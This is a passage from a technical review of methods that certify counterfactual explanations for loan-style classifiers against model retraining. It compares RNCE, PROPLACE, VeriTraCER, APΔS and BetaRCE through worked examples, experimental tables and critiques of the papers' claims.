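On the base model, raising x₁ by one unit adds the same margin as lowering x₂ by one unit, so the base method may choose either. In the worst case, the two changes add different margins. If the solver lowers x₂, the wrapper succeeds at ε = 0.4 with [1, 0.6], a distance of 1.4 from the application. If the solver raises x₁, the wrapper continues to ε = 1 and returns [3, 2], a distance of 2. The nearest point that passes is about [1, 0.609], at a distance of 1.39.

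The wrapper can also fail to find a certified counterfactual. Jiang and colleagues call it incomplete because one might appear after the last permitted attempt. But more attempts may not help, because the MILP method ranks changes by their effect on the base model. For example, a linear model with a margin of 0.4x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.05, features between 0 and 1, a fixed bias and a radius of 0.5 rejects the input [0, 1]. The counterfactual [0, 0] has a margin of 0.05 on every model in the box, because features of zero cancel any change in the weights. The MILP method never proposes it. Raising x₁ adds more margin per unit than lowering x₂, so the method raises x₁ to 1 before it changes x₂. Every candidate along this path fails, including the last one, [1, 0], which has a lowest margin of −0.05.

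Whether the search finds a certified counterfactual depends partly on the base method. The MILP version found them throughout the 2024 experiments at the radius it targeted, but the gradient versions sometimes did not. Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to local optima.

When the wrapper fails to find a robust counterfactual, the 2022 algorithm reports the failure. The 2024 version instead returns its last candidate, on the assumption that later candidates are more robust than earlier ones. A lender using the 2024 version therefore needs to see whether that candidate passed the final check before promising the applicant anything.

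### Searching the training data

RNCE, short for Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations, starts from real people in the training data instead of relying on a base method. Jiang and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Build the program for the chosen radius and, if the lender wants strict Δ-robustness, check that every model in the box refuses the original application.
2. Collect candidate records from the training data. One setting keeps every record that the base model approves, and the other keeps only those that pass the robustness check.
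3. Store the candidates in a k-d tree, a data structure that finds nearby points quickly.
4. Go through the candidates from nearest to farthest until one passes the check, and return it or use it as the start of a line search.

The settings in step 2 lead to the same nearest certified record but differ in when the records are checked. Checking all the records in advance requires solving many programs, but each new applicant then needs only a lookup. Checking them on demand saves work when few applicants need an explanation.

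The optional line search looks for a closer certified point on the straight line from the record back to the application. It tries smaller and smaller fractions of the distance and keeps a point only if it passes. In the published pseudocode, the fraction falls by 0.05 each time but multiplies the distance from the application to the latest point kept. If the first three points all pass, they lie at 95%, 85.5% and about 72.7% of the original distance.

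Suppose the nearest certified record for the application [1, 2] is [3, 1]. Without the line search, RNCE returns this record, at a distance of 3 and with a lowest margin of 1.25. With the line search, it returns a point 58.1% of the way from the application to the record, at about [2.16, 1.42], which reduces the distance to 1.74. The next point it tries, at 43.6%, fails.

A search is sound if every counterfactual it returns passes the check, and complete if it finds one whenever one exists. RNCE is sound because it checks each point before returning it. It is complete if at least one training record passes the check for the desired class. Otherwise it returns nothing, even if certified counterfactuals exist elsewhere. In the example, if the only approved training record were [2.5, 2], which fails the check, RNCE would return nothing, although [1, 0.6] passes.

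A training record also has the advantage that somebody actually had its combination of features. The line search can lose this advantage because, halfway between an employed and an unemployed person, a binary employment feature equals 0.5, a value no real person can have.

### PROPLACE and the nearest certified point

PROPLACE, the method introduced in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, puts the certificate into the definition of the counterfactual. It solves this problem:

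minimise d(x, x′) subject to z_m(x′) ≥ 0 for every model m in the weight box, and x′ ∈ P

Here z_m(x′) is the margin that model m gives to x′, and P is a set of plausible inputs. This is a robust optimisation problem, meaning that a constraint must hold for every value of an uncertain quantity, in this case the changed model. This gives infinitely many constraints, which a solver cannot handle all at once.

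PROPLACE therefore keeps a short list of models, which at first contains only the base model, and alternates between two problems. The outer problem is to find the nearest plausible input that every model on the list assigns to the desired class. The inner problem is to find the model in the box that gives this input the lowest margin. If that margin is non-negative, the search ends. Otherwise, PROPLACE adds that model to the list and solves the outer problem again.

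The outer problem covers only the models already on the list, so its solution is never farther from the application than the nearest certified point in P. A candidate that passes must therefore be that nearest point. The wrapper does not guarantee this, which is why it could overshoot to [3, 2] in the example above.

In the outer problem, the input is unknown but the weights of each listed model are fixed. The program contains a copy of the network for each model. Each copy has its own real and binary variables, but all the copies share the same input. Each round therefore makes the program larger. For a network with 40 hidden units, ten models require 400 binary variables.

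The inner problem is the same task as the robustness check, but the paper's printed version has two faults. It maximises the network's output, although the preceding definition requires the lowest output. It also multiplies the weights, which it treats as variables, by the variable outputs of the previous layer, so for a network with more than one layer of weights it isn't a mixed-integer linear program as stated. The check by Jiang and colleagues avoids both faults by minimising the margin under linear constraints. Its solution also gives the weights of the worst model, which PROPLACE needs for its list.

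#### The plausible region

To construct P, PROPLACE finds the k training records nearest to the application that pass the robustness check. P is the convex hull of these records and the application itself, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Including the application lets the search reach points closer to the boundary, because the certified records alone would often be too far inside the approved class.

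The only certified record is [3, 1], so P is the line segment from [3, 1] to [1, 2]. The first outer problem returns [1.67, 1.67], where the base model's margin is zero. At this point, the worst model in the box has a margin of −0.65, so it is added to the list. The second outer problem returns [2.12, 1.44], which passes the worst-case check. The table compares this result with those of the other searches on the same network.

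| Search | Counterfactual | Distance | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper, if the base method raises x₁ | [3, 2] | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Wrapper, if the base method lowers x₂ | [1, 0.6] | 1.40 | 0.01 |
| RNCE | [3, 1] | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| RNCE with line search | [2.16, 1.42] | 1.74 | 0.06 |
| PROPLACE with one neighbour | [2.12, 1.44] | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Nearest certified point without a plausibility condition | [1, 0.609] | 1.39 | 0.00 |

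The counterfactual requires a larger change here because the region rules out lowering x₂ without also raising x₁. Whether that restriction is reasonable depends on how well a convex hull represents real applicants. The average of two plausible applicants may be implausible, especially if the data form separate clusters. The MILP can also require whole-number values for categorical features or fix features that the applicant cannot change.

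#### Why the alternation ends

Proving that the alternation stops requires two small tolerances, σ > t > 0. Each new candidate must have a margin of at least σ on every listed model, and the search stops once the candidate's lowest margin in the box is at least σ − t. If the search continues after a round, that round's candidate has a margin below σ − t on the model just found. Every later candidate must have a margin of at least σ on that model, so the two margins differ by more than t.

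The margin of a ReLU network can change by at most some constant L per unit of distance, so the two candidates must be more than t/L apart. This is true of every pair. Balls of diameter t/L around the candidates therefore do not overlap, and only a limited number of them fit into a bounded region. If all the candidates lie within a ball of radius R and there are n features, the number of rounds without success is less than:

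(2RL/t + 1)ⁿ

The paper introduces L for the base model but also applies it to the harmful models, so the argument needs one constant for the whole box. Such a constant exists because the weights are bounded. The certified records that define P must also have a lowest margin of at least σ, instead of at least zero, or the stricter problem may have no solution.

The bound shows that the alternation must end, but it is useless for predicting running time. With 10 features, R = 1, L = 10 and t = 0.01, it allows about 10³³ rounds.

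#### How PROPLACE compares with earlier methods

The PROPLACE paper tests the method on four datasets, which concern income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and credit (Give Me Some Credit and HELOC). It uses 50 refused inputs from each dataset and networks with two hidden layers. Each cell of the next table gives the average distance, followed by the local outlier factor, for which values near 1 are best. RobXNN is a nearest-neighbour method with a different robustness test.

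| Method | Certified | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPLACE | 100% | 0.046 / 1.22 | 0.039 / 1.24 | 0.058 / 1.24 | 0.057 / 1.04 |
| Wrapper with MILP | 100% | 0.024 / 1.69 | 0.040 / 1.71 | 0.059 / 2.08 | 0.044 / 2.48 |
| Wrapper with Proto | 55% on Adult, otherwise 100% | 0.068 / 1.60 | 0.084 / 1.36 | 0.066 / 1.49 | 0.057 / 1.21 |
| RobXNN | 30% to 96% | 0.064 / 1.28 | 0.050 / 1.11 | 0.073 / 1.35 | 0.073 / 1.04 |
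| ROAR | 88% to 100% | 0.279 / 1.96 | 0.219 / 2.84 | 0.188 / 4.22 | 0.109 / 1.57 |

PROPLACE and the MILP wrapper both produced only certified counterfactuals. PROPLACE's were much closer to real data, but on Adult they required nearly twice as much change to the input as the wrapper's. On COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit they required slightly less change, even though restricting counterfactuals to a plausible region can only increase the change needed. This is what one would expect if the wrapper moves counterfactuals further than certification requires.

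All of PROPLACE's counterfactuals also stayed valid on 20 retrained models per dataset. Ten were trained on both halves of the data and ten on the first half with 1% removed, all with new random seeds. The certificate does not guarantee this result, because such models may lie outside the weight box. The experimenters also tuned every method's settings to maximise this validity, which partly explains the perfect score.

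The PROPLACE abstract states that existing methods for this form of robustness "are not sound or complete". This is true of ROAR, which does not check its result and may miss the best solution. The 2022 wrapper is incomplete, as Jiang and colleagues wrote, but it is sound under the usual definition, because it returns only counterfactuals that pass the check and otherwise reports failure.

The experiments suggest where the claim comes from. If the Proto wrapper had followed the 2022 algorithm, it would have returned nothing for the Adult inputs on which it failed. But the certified share in the table is 55%, which fits an implementation that returns its last candidate when it fails, as the unsound 2024 pseudocode does.

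Like RNCE, PROPLACE is complete only if at least one training record passes the check. Otherwise, P shrinks to the refused application. The wrapper can still succeed in that case if its base method proposes a certified point outside the data. In the linear example above, however, with [0, 0] in the training data, PROPLACE finds a certified counterfactual and the wrapper never does. Unlike the 2022 algorithm, PROPLACE does not require every model in the box to refuse the original application, so its certificates are Δ-robust but not necessarily strictly Δ-robust.

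### Training the classifier for certificates

All of these searches take the base model as given, but the choice of base model can determine whether any certificate exists. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (Meyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares three equally accurate linear models with margins of x₁ − x₂ − 2, x₁ − x₂ − 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ − 2.5. The input (4, 1) has a positive margin on all three, and its counterfactual needs a negative one. Every parameter can move by 2.

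The nearest robust counterfactual is (0, 0) for the model with the constant −2 and (0, 0.5), which is closer, for the model with −2.5. The model with −1.5 has no robust counterfactual, because its box includes a member with both weights at zero and a bias of 0.5, which puts every input in the positive class.

Their method, VeriTraCER, therefore trains a classifier f together with a generator g, a second network that produces a counterfactual x′ for each input x. It extends CounterNet, an earlier method that trains the same two parts without regard to robustness. In each round of training, the generator proposes counterfactuals, then a gradient step improves the classifier and another improves the generator. The two steps reduce these losses:

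classifier loss = λ₁ · accuracy loss + λ₂ · robustness loss

generator loss = λ₃ · distance loss + λ₄ · validity loss + λ₂ · robustness loss

The accuracy loss compares the classifier's output with the true label. The distance loss grows as x′ moves away from x, and the validity loss grows as the current classifier's output at x′ moves away from the desired class. The robustness loss is the largest squared error at x′ among the models in a change set. Because the robustness loss appears in both training objectives, training can reduce it by moving the counterfactuals or the decision boundary. The four λ values set the balance among these losses.

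Finding the worst model exactly at every training step would take too long, so VeriTraCER minimises an upper bound on the robustness loss. A small bound guarantees a small loss on every model in the set. Interval arithmetic provides one such bound, and CROWN-IBP, which combines it with linear bounds on the network's output, provides one at least as tight. Meyer and colleagues add Simul-CROWN and prove that it gives a valid upper bound on the loss, at least as tight as CROWN-IBP's.

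#### A smaller change set

Simul-CROWN gains precision by narrowing the change set from the whole weight box to the models in it that keep the base model's decision on the original input x. CROWN-IBP bounds each model's outputs at x and x′ by linear functions of the weights. Simul-CROWN then looks for the weights that are worst for x′ among those that might still preserve the decision on x. This is a linear program with one constraint besides the limits on each weight, and a greedy algorithm solves it by sorting the weights. Unlike a general solver, the greedy algorithm preserves the chain of gradients that training needs.

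In the paper's example, the margin is again x₁ − x₂ − 2 with a radius of 2, and the counterfactual for (4, 1) is (−4, −1). A check over the whole box fails because the margin at the counterfactual reaches 7, for the model with weights of −1 and −3 and a bias of 0. That model also reverses the decision on (4, 1), where its margin is −7. If models that reverse this decision are excluded, the highest margin at the counterfactual falls to 0, exactly on the threshold, which is enough to prove robustness under the paper's criterion.

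Meyer and colleagues justify the exclusion by arguing that a counterfactual no longer matters once the model's decision on the original input has changed. This holds only for applicants who have not yet acted on the counterfactual. The excluded models include any that would approve the old application and refuse the new one. Under such a model, someone who has spent months following the bank's advice would be worse off than if they had ignored it. A Δ-robust counterfactual avoids this problem because its certificate covers every model in the box.

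VeriTraCER also sets the radius differently, using a separate one for each layer equal to a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. With a single fixed radius, training could make a model appear more robust just by scaling up its parameters. For example, multiplying all the parameters of a linear classifier by 10 leaves its decisions the same but makes its margins ten times larger, so it can more easily withstand changes within a fixed radius. Tying the radius to the size of the weights prevents this.

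#### What the training achieved

After training, Meyer and colleagues used Simul-CROWN to certify counterfactuals on test data. The certified share was 70% on HELOC, 81% on Taiwanese credit data and 97% on data about students in online courses. At the same radii, CounterNet reached 26% on HELOC and 0% on the other two. ROAR and SNS, the search method of Black and colleagues, reached 0% on all three. The paper's conclusion describes the certified rate as "typically over 90%", but the rate exceeded 90% on only one of the three datasets. These shares cannot be compared with those for PROPLACE, because the radius varies by layer and the change set excludes models that alter the original decision.

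Training with a tighter bound did not consistently help. On the Taiwanese data, the certified share was 90% after training with plain interval arithmetic and 81% after training with Simul-CROWN, although Simul-CROWN did the final certification in both cases. On the student data, the shares were 88% for interval arithmetic and 97% for Simul-CROWN. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the versions.

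The trained generator produces a counterfactual almost instantly, but training is much slower and its counterfactuals require larger changes. On HELOC, the average distance was 0.099, compared with 0.032 for ROAR. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, it was 0.250, compared with 0.038 for SNS. Most of the extra distance comes from the generator rather than the robustness loss, since CounterNet's distances on the two datasets were 0.107 and 0.220.

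Most of CounterNet's counterfactuals also remained valid on models that the researchers actually retrained. After further training on shifted data, 98.1% of its counterfactuals for the heart recordings remained valid, compared with 98.7% of VeriTraCER's. On the Taiwanese data, 82% of CounterNet's counterfactuals were valid on models trained from other random seeds, although none had a certificate. Of VeriTraCER's counterfactuals, 81% had a certificate and 88% were valid on those models.

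## Statistical certificates from sampled models

A worst-case check gives no certificate if even one model in the weight box, however unusual, fails to assign the counterfactual its intended class. Marzari and colleagues object that this discards good counterfactuals. They also prove that deciding whether the box contains a model that fails in this way is NP-complete, so an exact check that is fast on every network probably doesn't exist. Their alternative, APΔS (Approximate Plausible Δ-Shift), tests a random sample of models from the box. The conference paper appeared in 2024, and a journal version, *Probabilistically robust counterfactual explanations under model changes* (2026), extends it. Stępka and colleagues' method, BetaRCE, also tests a sample, but of retrained models.

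### How many models to test

APΔS makes n copies of the base model and changes every weight and bias in each copy by a random amount, drawn uniformly between −δ and δ. The counterfactual passes if all n copies assign it the desired class.

Let p be the share of the box that approves the counterfactual. One random copy approves with probability p, so all n approve with probability pⁿ. If p is below some required share R, then pⁿ is below Rⁿ. The chance that the test passes a counterfactual that falls short of R is therefore less than Rⁿ, and the test has a confidence of at least:

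α = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − α) / ln R

The conference paper derives the same formula from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits, which are bounds that contain a stated share of a distribution. The share of the box with outputs above the lowest output among the n sampled models is a random quantity between 0 and 1 with density nxⁿ⁻¹. Integrating that density from R to 1 gives 1 − Rⁿ, the probability that the share is at least R. This derivation gives slightly more than a pass or a failure, because it shows with confidence α that at least a share R of the box has outputs above the lowest sampled output.

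For R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, the formula gives 1,378.1. Marzari and colleagues use 1,378 models, though strictly the number should round up to 1,379. The certificate then leaves at most 0.5% of the box uncovered. The conference paper gives this share as 0.05, which would be 5%, and the 2025 preprint of the journal version has the same error.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a large network needs no more samples than a small one. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the sample. At 99.9% confidence, raising the share of the box covered from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the sample from 6,905 models to 69,075, and no finite sample covers the whole box.

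The test often rejects counterfactuals that meet the 99.5% standard. One that is valid for 99.9% of the models in the box passes only one run in four, because 1,378 draws will usually include a model for which it is invalid. In the nine-parameter network from the first section, the counterfactual [2.5, 2] is invalid for roughly one model in 1,200 in the box of radius 0.05, so it passes about a third of the time. If a bank reran the test until the counterfactual passed, the stated confidence would no longer hold.

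### The largest passing radius

APΔS can also estimate how large a weight change a counterfactual tolerates. It searches over the radius as follows:

1. Test the counterfactual at a radius of 0.0001. If any sampled model refuses it, return 0.
2. Double the radius and test again with new samples, until a test fails.
3. Bisect between the last radius that passed and the first that failed, until they are at most 0.0001 apart.
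4. Return the largest radius that passed.

Finding a radius of 0.115 takes 22 tests. The radius passes at 0.1024 after ten doublings and fails at 0.2048, and ten bisections then narrow the interval between these two values. Each test uses 1,378 models, so the search takes about 30,000 evaluations of the network.

Let δ* be the exact worst-case radius, the largest at which every model in the box approves. No test at or below δ* can fail, so the search always returns at least δ* minus its final gap of 0.0001. The conference paper leaves out the gap, and the journal preprint corrects this. Above δ*, some models refuse, but they may be so rare that a sample contains none, and the search then continues past δ*. This is intended, since the certificate only concerns a share of the box, but it means that the returned radius is not a lower bound on δ* and can't be quoted as a worst-case radius.

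The search also lowers the confidence. The 99.9% figure applies to a single test at a radius chosen in advance, but the search chooses its radius based on which tests pass. Each test has up to a 0.1% chance of passing a radius where the approving share is too small, so the chance of at least one such error over 22 tests could be as high as 2.2%.

A bank can fix this by drawing one fresh sample of models at the returned radius and issuing the certificate only if all of them approve. The full confidence then applies, because the radius no longer depends on the sample used to test it. Alternatively, the bank can limit itself in advance to 22 tests and use 1,995 models in each, which keeps the total chance of error below 0.1%.

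The same applies when the bank searches for a counterfactual. Marzari and colleagues put their test inside the iterative wrapper of Jiang and colleagues, which proposes more distant candidates until one passes. Each inadequate candidate is another chance for a false pass, so the last one needs a fresh sample too. (Their pseudocode calls the radius search at this step but compares its result with 1, as though it were the share of approving models. The accompanying text describes a single test with 1,378 models.)

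### Comparisons with exact results

Marzari and colleagues checked APΔS on a network with one input, two hidden units and four weights. They required a share of 90% and sampled 100,000 models, although 875 would have given the confidence they wanted, 1 − 10⁻⁴⁰. The search returned a radius of 0.115.

To measure what share of the models in that box approve the input, they divided the box into smaller ones and bounded the outputs of each with interval arithmetic. If a sub-box's output range straddles the threshold, the procedure halves one of its weight intervals and checks both halves. Every model in a robust sub-box approves the input, so the total size of these sub-boxes gives a proven lower bound on the approving share. After seven rounds, about 92% of the box was robust and ten sub-boxes, each 1/128 of the original, remained undecided. Even if every model in those ten rejected the input,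 the rejecting share would be about 8%, within the permitted 10%.

This confirms the certificate on one example, but it is a weak test. All 100,000 sampled models approved the input, which supports an approval share of about 99.99%, so nearly all of the undecided 8% must approve it too. The journal preprint gives the network's weights to two decimals. With these weights and the threshold at a margin of zero, the exact worst-case radius is about 0.109, slightly less than the 0.115 that sampling found. Only a few models per million in the box of radius 0.115 reject the input, all near one corner.

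On real data, the gap between the two radii was wider. Marzari and colleagues ran the same doubling and bisection search with a MILP solver in place of sampling, for 50 counterfactuals per dataset. On diabetes data, the average radius was 0.11 with the solver and 0.17 with APΔS at R = 0.995 and α = 0.999. On US Small Business Administration (SBA) loan data, it was 0.11 with the solver and 0.21 with APΔS.

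Looser settings produced much larger radii. With both R and α at 0.6, the average radius on the diabetes data was 2.46, over twenty times the exact figure. R and α affect the test only by determining the sample size, which is just two models when both are 0.6. A large radius from APΔS may therefore reflect a small sample as easily as a robust counterfactual.

The next table compares the counterfactuals that the same wrapper produces with the MILP check and with the weaker test, APΔS, at equal radii. Each cell gives the average distance from the original input and the average LOF score, here on a scale from −1 (outliers) to +1 (inliers).

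| Dataset | Radius | With the MILP check | With APΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.212 / −0.48 | 0.077 / 1.00 |
| Air pollution (no2) | 0.02 | 0.059 / 1.00 | 0.042 / 1.00 |
| SBA loans | 0.11 | 0.018 / −0.88 | 0.009 / 0.44 |
| German credit | 0.05 | 0.031 / 1.00 | 0.028 / 1.00 |

APΔS gave closer counterfactuals on every dataset and more plausible ones on two, because it accepts candidates that the exact check rejects. This supports the objection that worst-case certificates can require much larger changes from the applicant. On the diabetes data, the recommended change was almost three times as large with the MILP check as with APΔS. Whether the extra protection justifies the larger change depends on how likely the bank is to end up with one of the excluded models, and their share of the box does not measure that likelihood.

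### What uniform sampling misses

Random changes to many weights mostly cancel out, but in the worst case they all add up, so the worst case can change the margin far more than random changes do. For example, if a linear model has 99 features and a bias, and every feature of the counterfactual equals 1, the margin changes by the sum of the 100 parameter changes.

In the worst case, every parameter falls by δ and the margin falls by 100δ. Under uniform sampling, each change has a mean of zero and a variance of δ²/3, so the sum has a standard deviation of:

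√(100 × δ²/3) ≈ 5.8δ

A counterfactual with a margin of 25δ has a quarter of what a worst-case certificate requires. A random model invalidates it only if the sum falls below −25δ, which is 4.3 standard deviations below the mean and happens for about six models in a million. A sample of 1,378 models therefore has about a 99% chance of containing none that invalidate the counterfactual, which is then certified.

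Yet if every parameter falls by δ/3, a third of the permitted radius, the margin drops by 33δ and the model rejects the applicant. The certificate remains true because such models take up almost none of the box's volume.

Ordinary training can produce such a change. In logistic regression, a gradient step on a single record changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding feature, and all in the same direction if the features are positive. A step on a refused applicant whose features all equal 1 lowers all 100 parameters by the same amount. If newer data contain many refused applicants who resemble the counterfactual, these steps add up. Uniform sampling treats the 100 changes as independent, even though they all depend on the same training records.

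The gap between the sampled and exact tests grows with the number of parameters. In this example, a counterfactual needs a margin of about 19δ to have an even chance of passing the sampled test, and 100δ to pass the exact test. With 10,000 parameters and all features equal to 1, these margins would be about 190δ and 10,000δ. The sample size is 1,378 in both cases, which makes APΔS practical for large networks, but the same certificate protects against a smaller fraction of the worst-case change when there are more parameters.

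### Sampling retrained models

BetaRCE replaces the weight box with a distribution of retrained models. The bank specifies which aspects of training may change, such as the random seed, the training records or the number of layers. Each draw is a complete training run with those aspects chosen at random. A counterfactual meets the standard if a model drawn this way approves it with probability at least R (δ in Stępka and colleagues' notation). The models need not share an architecture or even be neural networks, and the experiments include boosted decision trees and logistic regression.

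The method starts from a counterfactual produced by another algorithm and uses Growing Spheres, a random search, to look for the nearest point that passes the test. Growing Spheres samples points in a ball around the starting counterfactual and halves the ball until no sampled point passes, then samples in successively larger shells until one does. The search minimises the distance to the starting counterfactual, rather than to the applicant's original data, to preserve the qualities the first algorithm was designed to produce.

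To test a point, BetaRCE counts how many of k retrained models approve it and estimates the unknown probability p by Bayesian inference. It begins with a prior, a distribution that represents what one assumes about p before seeing any results. The prior here is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to:

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Each approval multiplies this density by p, and each refusal multiplies it by 1 − p. After z approvals among k models, the posterior is therefore a Beta distribution with parameters a + z and b + k − z. The point passes if the posterior probability that p exceeds R is at least α, or equivalently, if the posterior's 1 − α quantile is at least R.

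#### Thirty-two models at a threshold of 0.9

In their main comparison, Stępka and colleagues set R to 0.9, α to 0.95 and k to 32. The result depends slightly on the prior, and their algorithm uses the Jeffreys prior, which sets a and b to 0.5. If all 32 models assign the counterfactual to the intended class, the posterior is Beta(32.5, 0.5), and its 5% quantile is 0.942.

Their appendix tabulates the highest threshold that each sample size can support, supposedly for the same prior, but the values fit a uniform prior (a = b = 1) and a two-sided interval. For 28 models and a level of 90%, for example, the table gives 0.902, which is the 29th root of 0.05. The next table shows how much this difference matters. Its last row uses no prior and gives the same bound that APΔS uses for 32 approvals, and the standard extension to samples with one refusal for 31.

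| Calculation of the 95% lower bound | All 32 approve | 31 of 32 approve |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, as in the algorithm | 0.942 | 0.884 |
| Uniform prior, as in the appendix table | 0.913 | 0.864 |
| No prior | 0.911 | 0.860 |

Under all three calculations, the point passes if all 32 models assign it the desired class and fails otherwise. At these settings, BetaRCE therefore applies the same pass rule as APΔS, but to a smaller sample from a different distribution. Supporting a threshold of 0.9 would have required only 18 unanimous models under the stated prior and 28 under the uniform prior, so 32 is more than enough under either.

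A counterfactual that has exactly a 0.9 probability of being valid on a sampled model will be valid on all 32 with probability 0.9³², or 3.4%. This calculation assumes that the counterfactual was chosen independently of the 32 models. But BetaRCE trains its models once and reuses them to test every candidate in the search. It then returns the nearest candidate that passes, so the same sample is used both to choose the counterfactual and to certify it.

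This does more harm when the search can move candidates in more directions. If candidates can move along only one line, and each model accepts every candidate beyond its own threshold, the search stops at the furthest of the 32 thresholds. A new model's threshold is further still with probability 1/33, so the expected validity is 97%. With more directions, the location of the nearest point that all 32 models accept can depend on several of them at once. For linear models with d adjustable features, the expected share of new models that reject the counterfactual can be as high as d/33. With ten features that is 30%, although real models are usually similar enough to keep the share well below that. As with APΔS, the remedy is to use a fresh sample for the final test, but here each extra model requires a training run.

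#### BetaRCE's experiments

Stępka and colleagues tested BetaRCE on six datasets, mostly with networks of three layers and 128 units per layer. They considered three kinds of change, each with its own sample of 32 models:

- Architecture: the new network has three to five layers and 64 to 256 units per layer, with the same training data.
- Bootstrap: the architecture stays the same, but the training set is a random resample of the original records, in which some appear more than once and others not at all.
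- Seed: only the random seed changes.

For each combination of dataset and change, they generated 90 counterfactuals across three data splits and checked each on 30 newly trained models. For five of the datasets, the table gives the share that remained valid. The first number in each cell is for counterfactuals straight from Growing Spheres, and the second is for BetaRCE with a threshold of 0.9.

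| Dataset | Architecture | Bootstrap | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.939 → 0.975 | 0.852 → 0.937 | 0.853 → 0.902 |
| HELOC | 0.862 → 0.935 | 0.794 → 0.880 | 0.752 → 0.902 |
| Wine | 0.877 → 0.959 | 0.837 → 0.926 | 0.877 → 0.954 |
| Breast cancer | 0.898 → 0.961 | 0.886 → 0.955 | 0.886 → 0.945 |
| Car evaluation | 0.761 → 0.850 | 0.826 → 0.948 | 0.766 → 0.972 |

BetaRCE raised validity in every cell, usually by five to ten percentage points. Average validity stayed below 0.9 in two cells, and also for architecture changes on the sixth dataset, Rice, where it was 0.850. Stępka and colleagues discuss only the shortfall on HELOC and attribute it to the confidence level, which allows an occasional error.

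That explanation is not very convincing. At 95% confidence, about one counterfactual in twenty may fall short, but the others should lie above 0.9, many of them well above, so the average should too. A more likely cause is that the search reuses the same 32 models, which also means that one unrepresentative sample can affect many counterfactuals at once.

Making counterfactuals robust increased their distance from the original input more for some model changes than for others. On HELOC, the average distance was 2.78 for Growing Spheres alone. With BetaRCE it rose to 2.91 for changes of seed, 2.93 for changes of architecture and 4.50 for bootstrap changes. RobX, an earlier method that looks for regions where the base model's output is stable, achieved validity of 0.955 to 0.991 on HELOC in its more cautious setting, at a distance of 3.94. For bootstrap changes, it therefore had higher validity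 and a shorter distance than BetaRCE. However, RobX's settings have no direct statistical meaning, so a bank could not have used them to request a validity of 0.9.

Stępka and colleagues also tested cases where the bank samples one kind of change but then makes another. The next table shows averages over several datasets, again with a threshold of 0.9. The first number in each cell is for starting counterfactuals from Growing Spheres, and the second is for those from DiCE, which generates several varied counterfactuals.

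| Models sampled by BetaRCE | Tested on architecture changes | Tested on bootstrap changes | Tested on seed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.913 / 0.937 | 0.865 / 0.875 | 0.923 / 0.930 |
| Bootstrap | 0.939 / 0.927 | 0.877 / 0.847 | 0.909 / 0.913 |
| Seed | 0.927 / 0.929 | 0.866 / 0.805 | 0.890 / 0.918 |

The guarantee applies only when the model changes in the same way as the sampled models. When the changes differed, validity often stayed above 0.9, but under bootstrap changes the average was below 0.9 whichever models BetaRCE had sampled. It fell to 0.805 when DiCE supplied the starting counterfactuals and the sampled models differed only in seed. A bank that samples models with different seeds and then retrains on different records should therefore expect lower validity than it requested.

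### Two meanings of a share

Both methods report a share of models, but the 99.5% from APΔS is a share of the box's volume, and a bank does not choose its next model at random from that box. The 90% from BetaRCE is the chance of approval under a training process that the bank might actually follow. Kostrzewa and Zięba accordingly describe BetaRCE's change set as a user-defined distribution, in contrast to the bounded parameter changes that RNCE covers.

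Neither certificate implies the other. A certificate for a small weight box usually does not cover networks trained from new random seeds, because their weights lie outside the box. A sample of 32 such networks may include none close to the base model, so their approval of the counterfactual does not show whether the base model would still approve it after a few more training steps.

BetaRCE's guarantee depends on whether the bank can specify its future training process and sample models from it today. The bank can easily simulate a change of seed or architecture, but it cannot sample next year's loan records because they do not exist yet. Resampling the old records imitates chance differences between samples from the same population, but if last year's applicants all had steady jobs, no resample will contain the effects of a recession. The bank could add simulated records, but the certificate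 would then depend on how accurately they represent future applicants.

The sampled models also take very different amounts of computation to produce. APΔS needs only random numbers to make a perturbed copy, so it can use 1,378 copies for each test. With BetaRCE, the bank would have to train 1,379 models to support a share of 99.5% with 99.9% confidence without relying on a prior. It could reuse them for many applicants, but *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that BetaRCE must query the whole ensemble for every candidate in its search. This is probably why BetaRCE's experiments stop at a threshold of 0.9, which allows one retrained model in ten to refuse an applicant who has done everything the bank advised.

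Many applicants may also be refused at once. Each certificate concerns one applicant and many possible models, but the bank will deploy a single model for everyone who returns. If the same 10% of retrained models refuse most of the certified counterfactuals, there is a 90% chance that nearly every applicant gets the promised loan and a 10% chance that hardly anyone does.

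## Guarantees based on predictions, loss or data instead of a weight bound

Retraining affects an applicant through the new model's decision, and a network's weights can change a lot while its predictions barely change. Hamman and colleagues therefore object to describing retraining by a bound on weight change. They retrained a network on two-dimensional synthetic data from different initial weights, and the decision boundary moved a lot where there were few training points and very little where there were many. They therefore limit how the predictions change, without bounding the change in the weights. Later authors limit the change in the training loss, in a probability distribution over the weights, or in the training data.

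### Naturally-occurring model change

Write f(x) for the base model's output after the sigmoid and F(x) for the changed model's. F is random, because the bank doesn't know in advance which model retraining will produce. Hamman and colleagues call a model change naturally occurring if it meets three conditions:

1. At every input x, the average of F(x) over the possible changed models equals f(x).
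2. At inputs that resemble real data, the variance of F(x) is at most a small constant ν.
3. All the possible changed models are Lipschitz continuous with the same constant γ. This means that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most γr.

The first two conditions are enough for a simple guarantee, although the paper does not use them this way. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that the changed model refuses a plausible counterfactual x′ is at most:

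ν / (ν + (f(x′) − 0.5)²)

If ν is 0.01 and the base model's output is 0.8, this probability is at most 10%. Hamman and colleagues use the Lipschitz condition to obtain much smaller failure probabilities, but this requires a further assumption.

### The Stability score and its theorem

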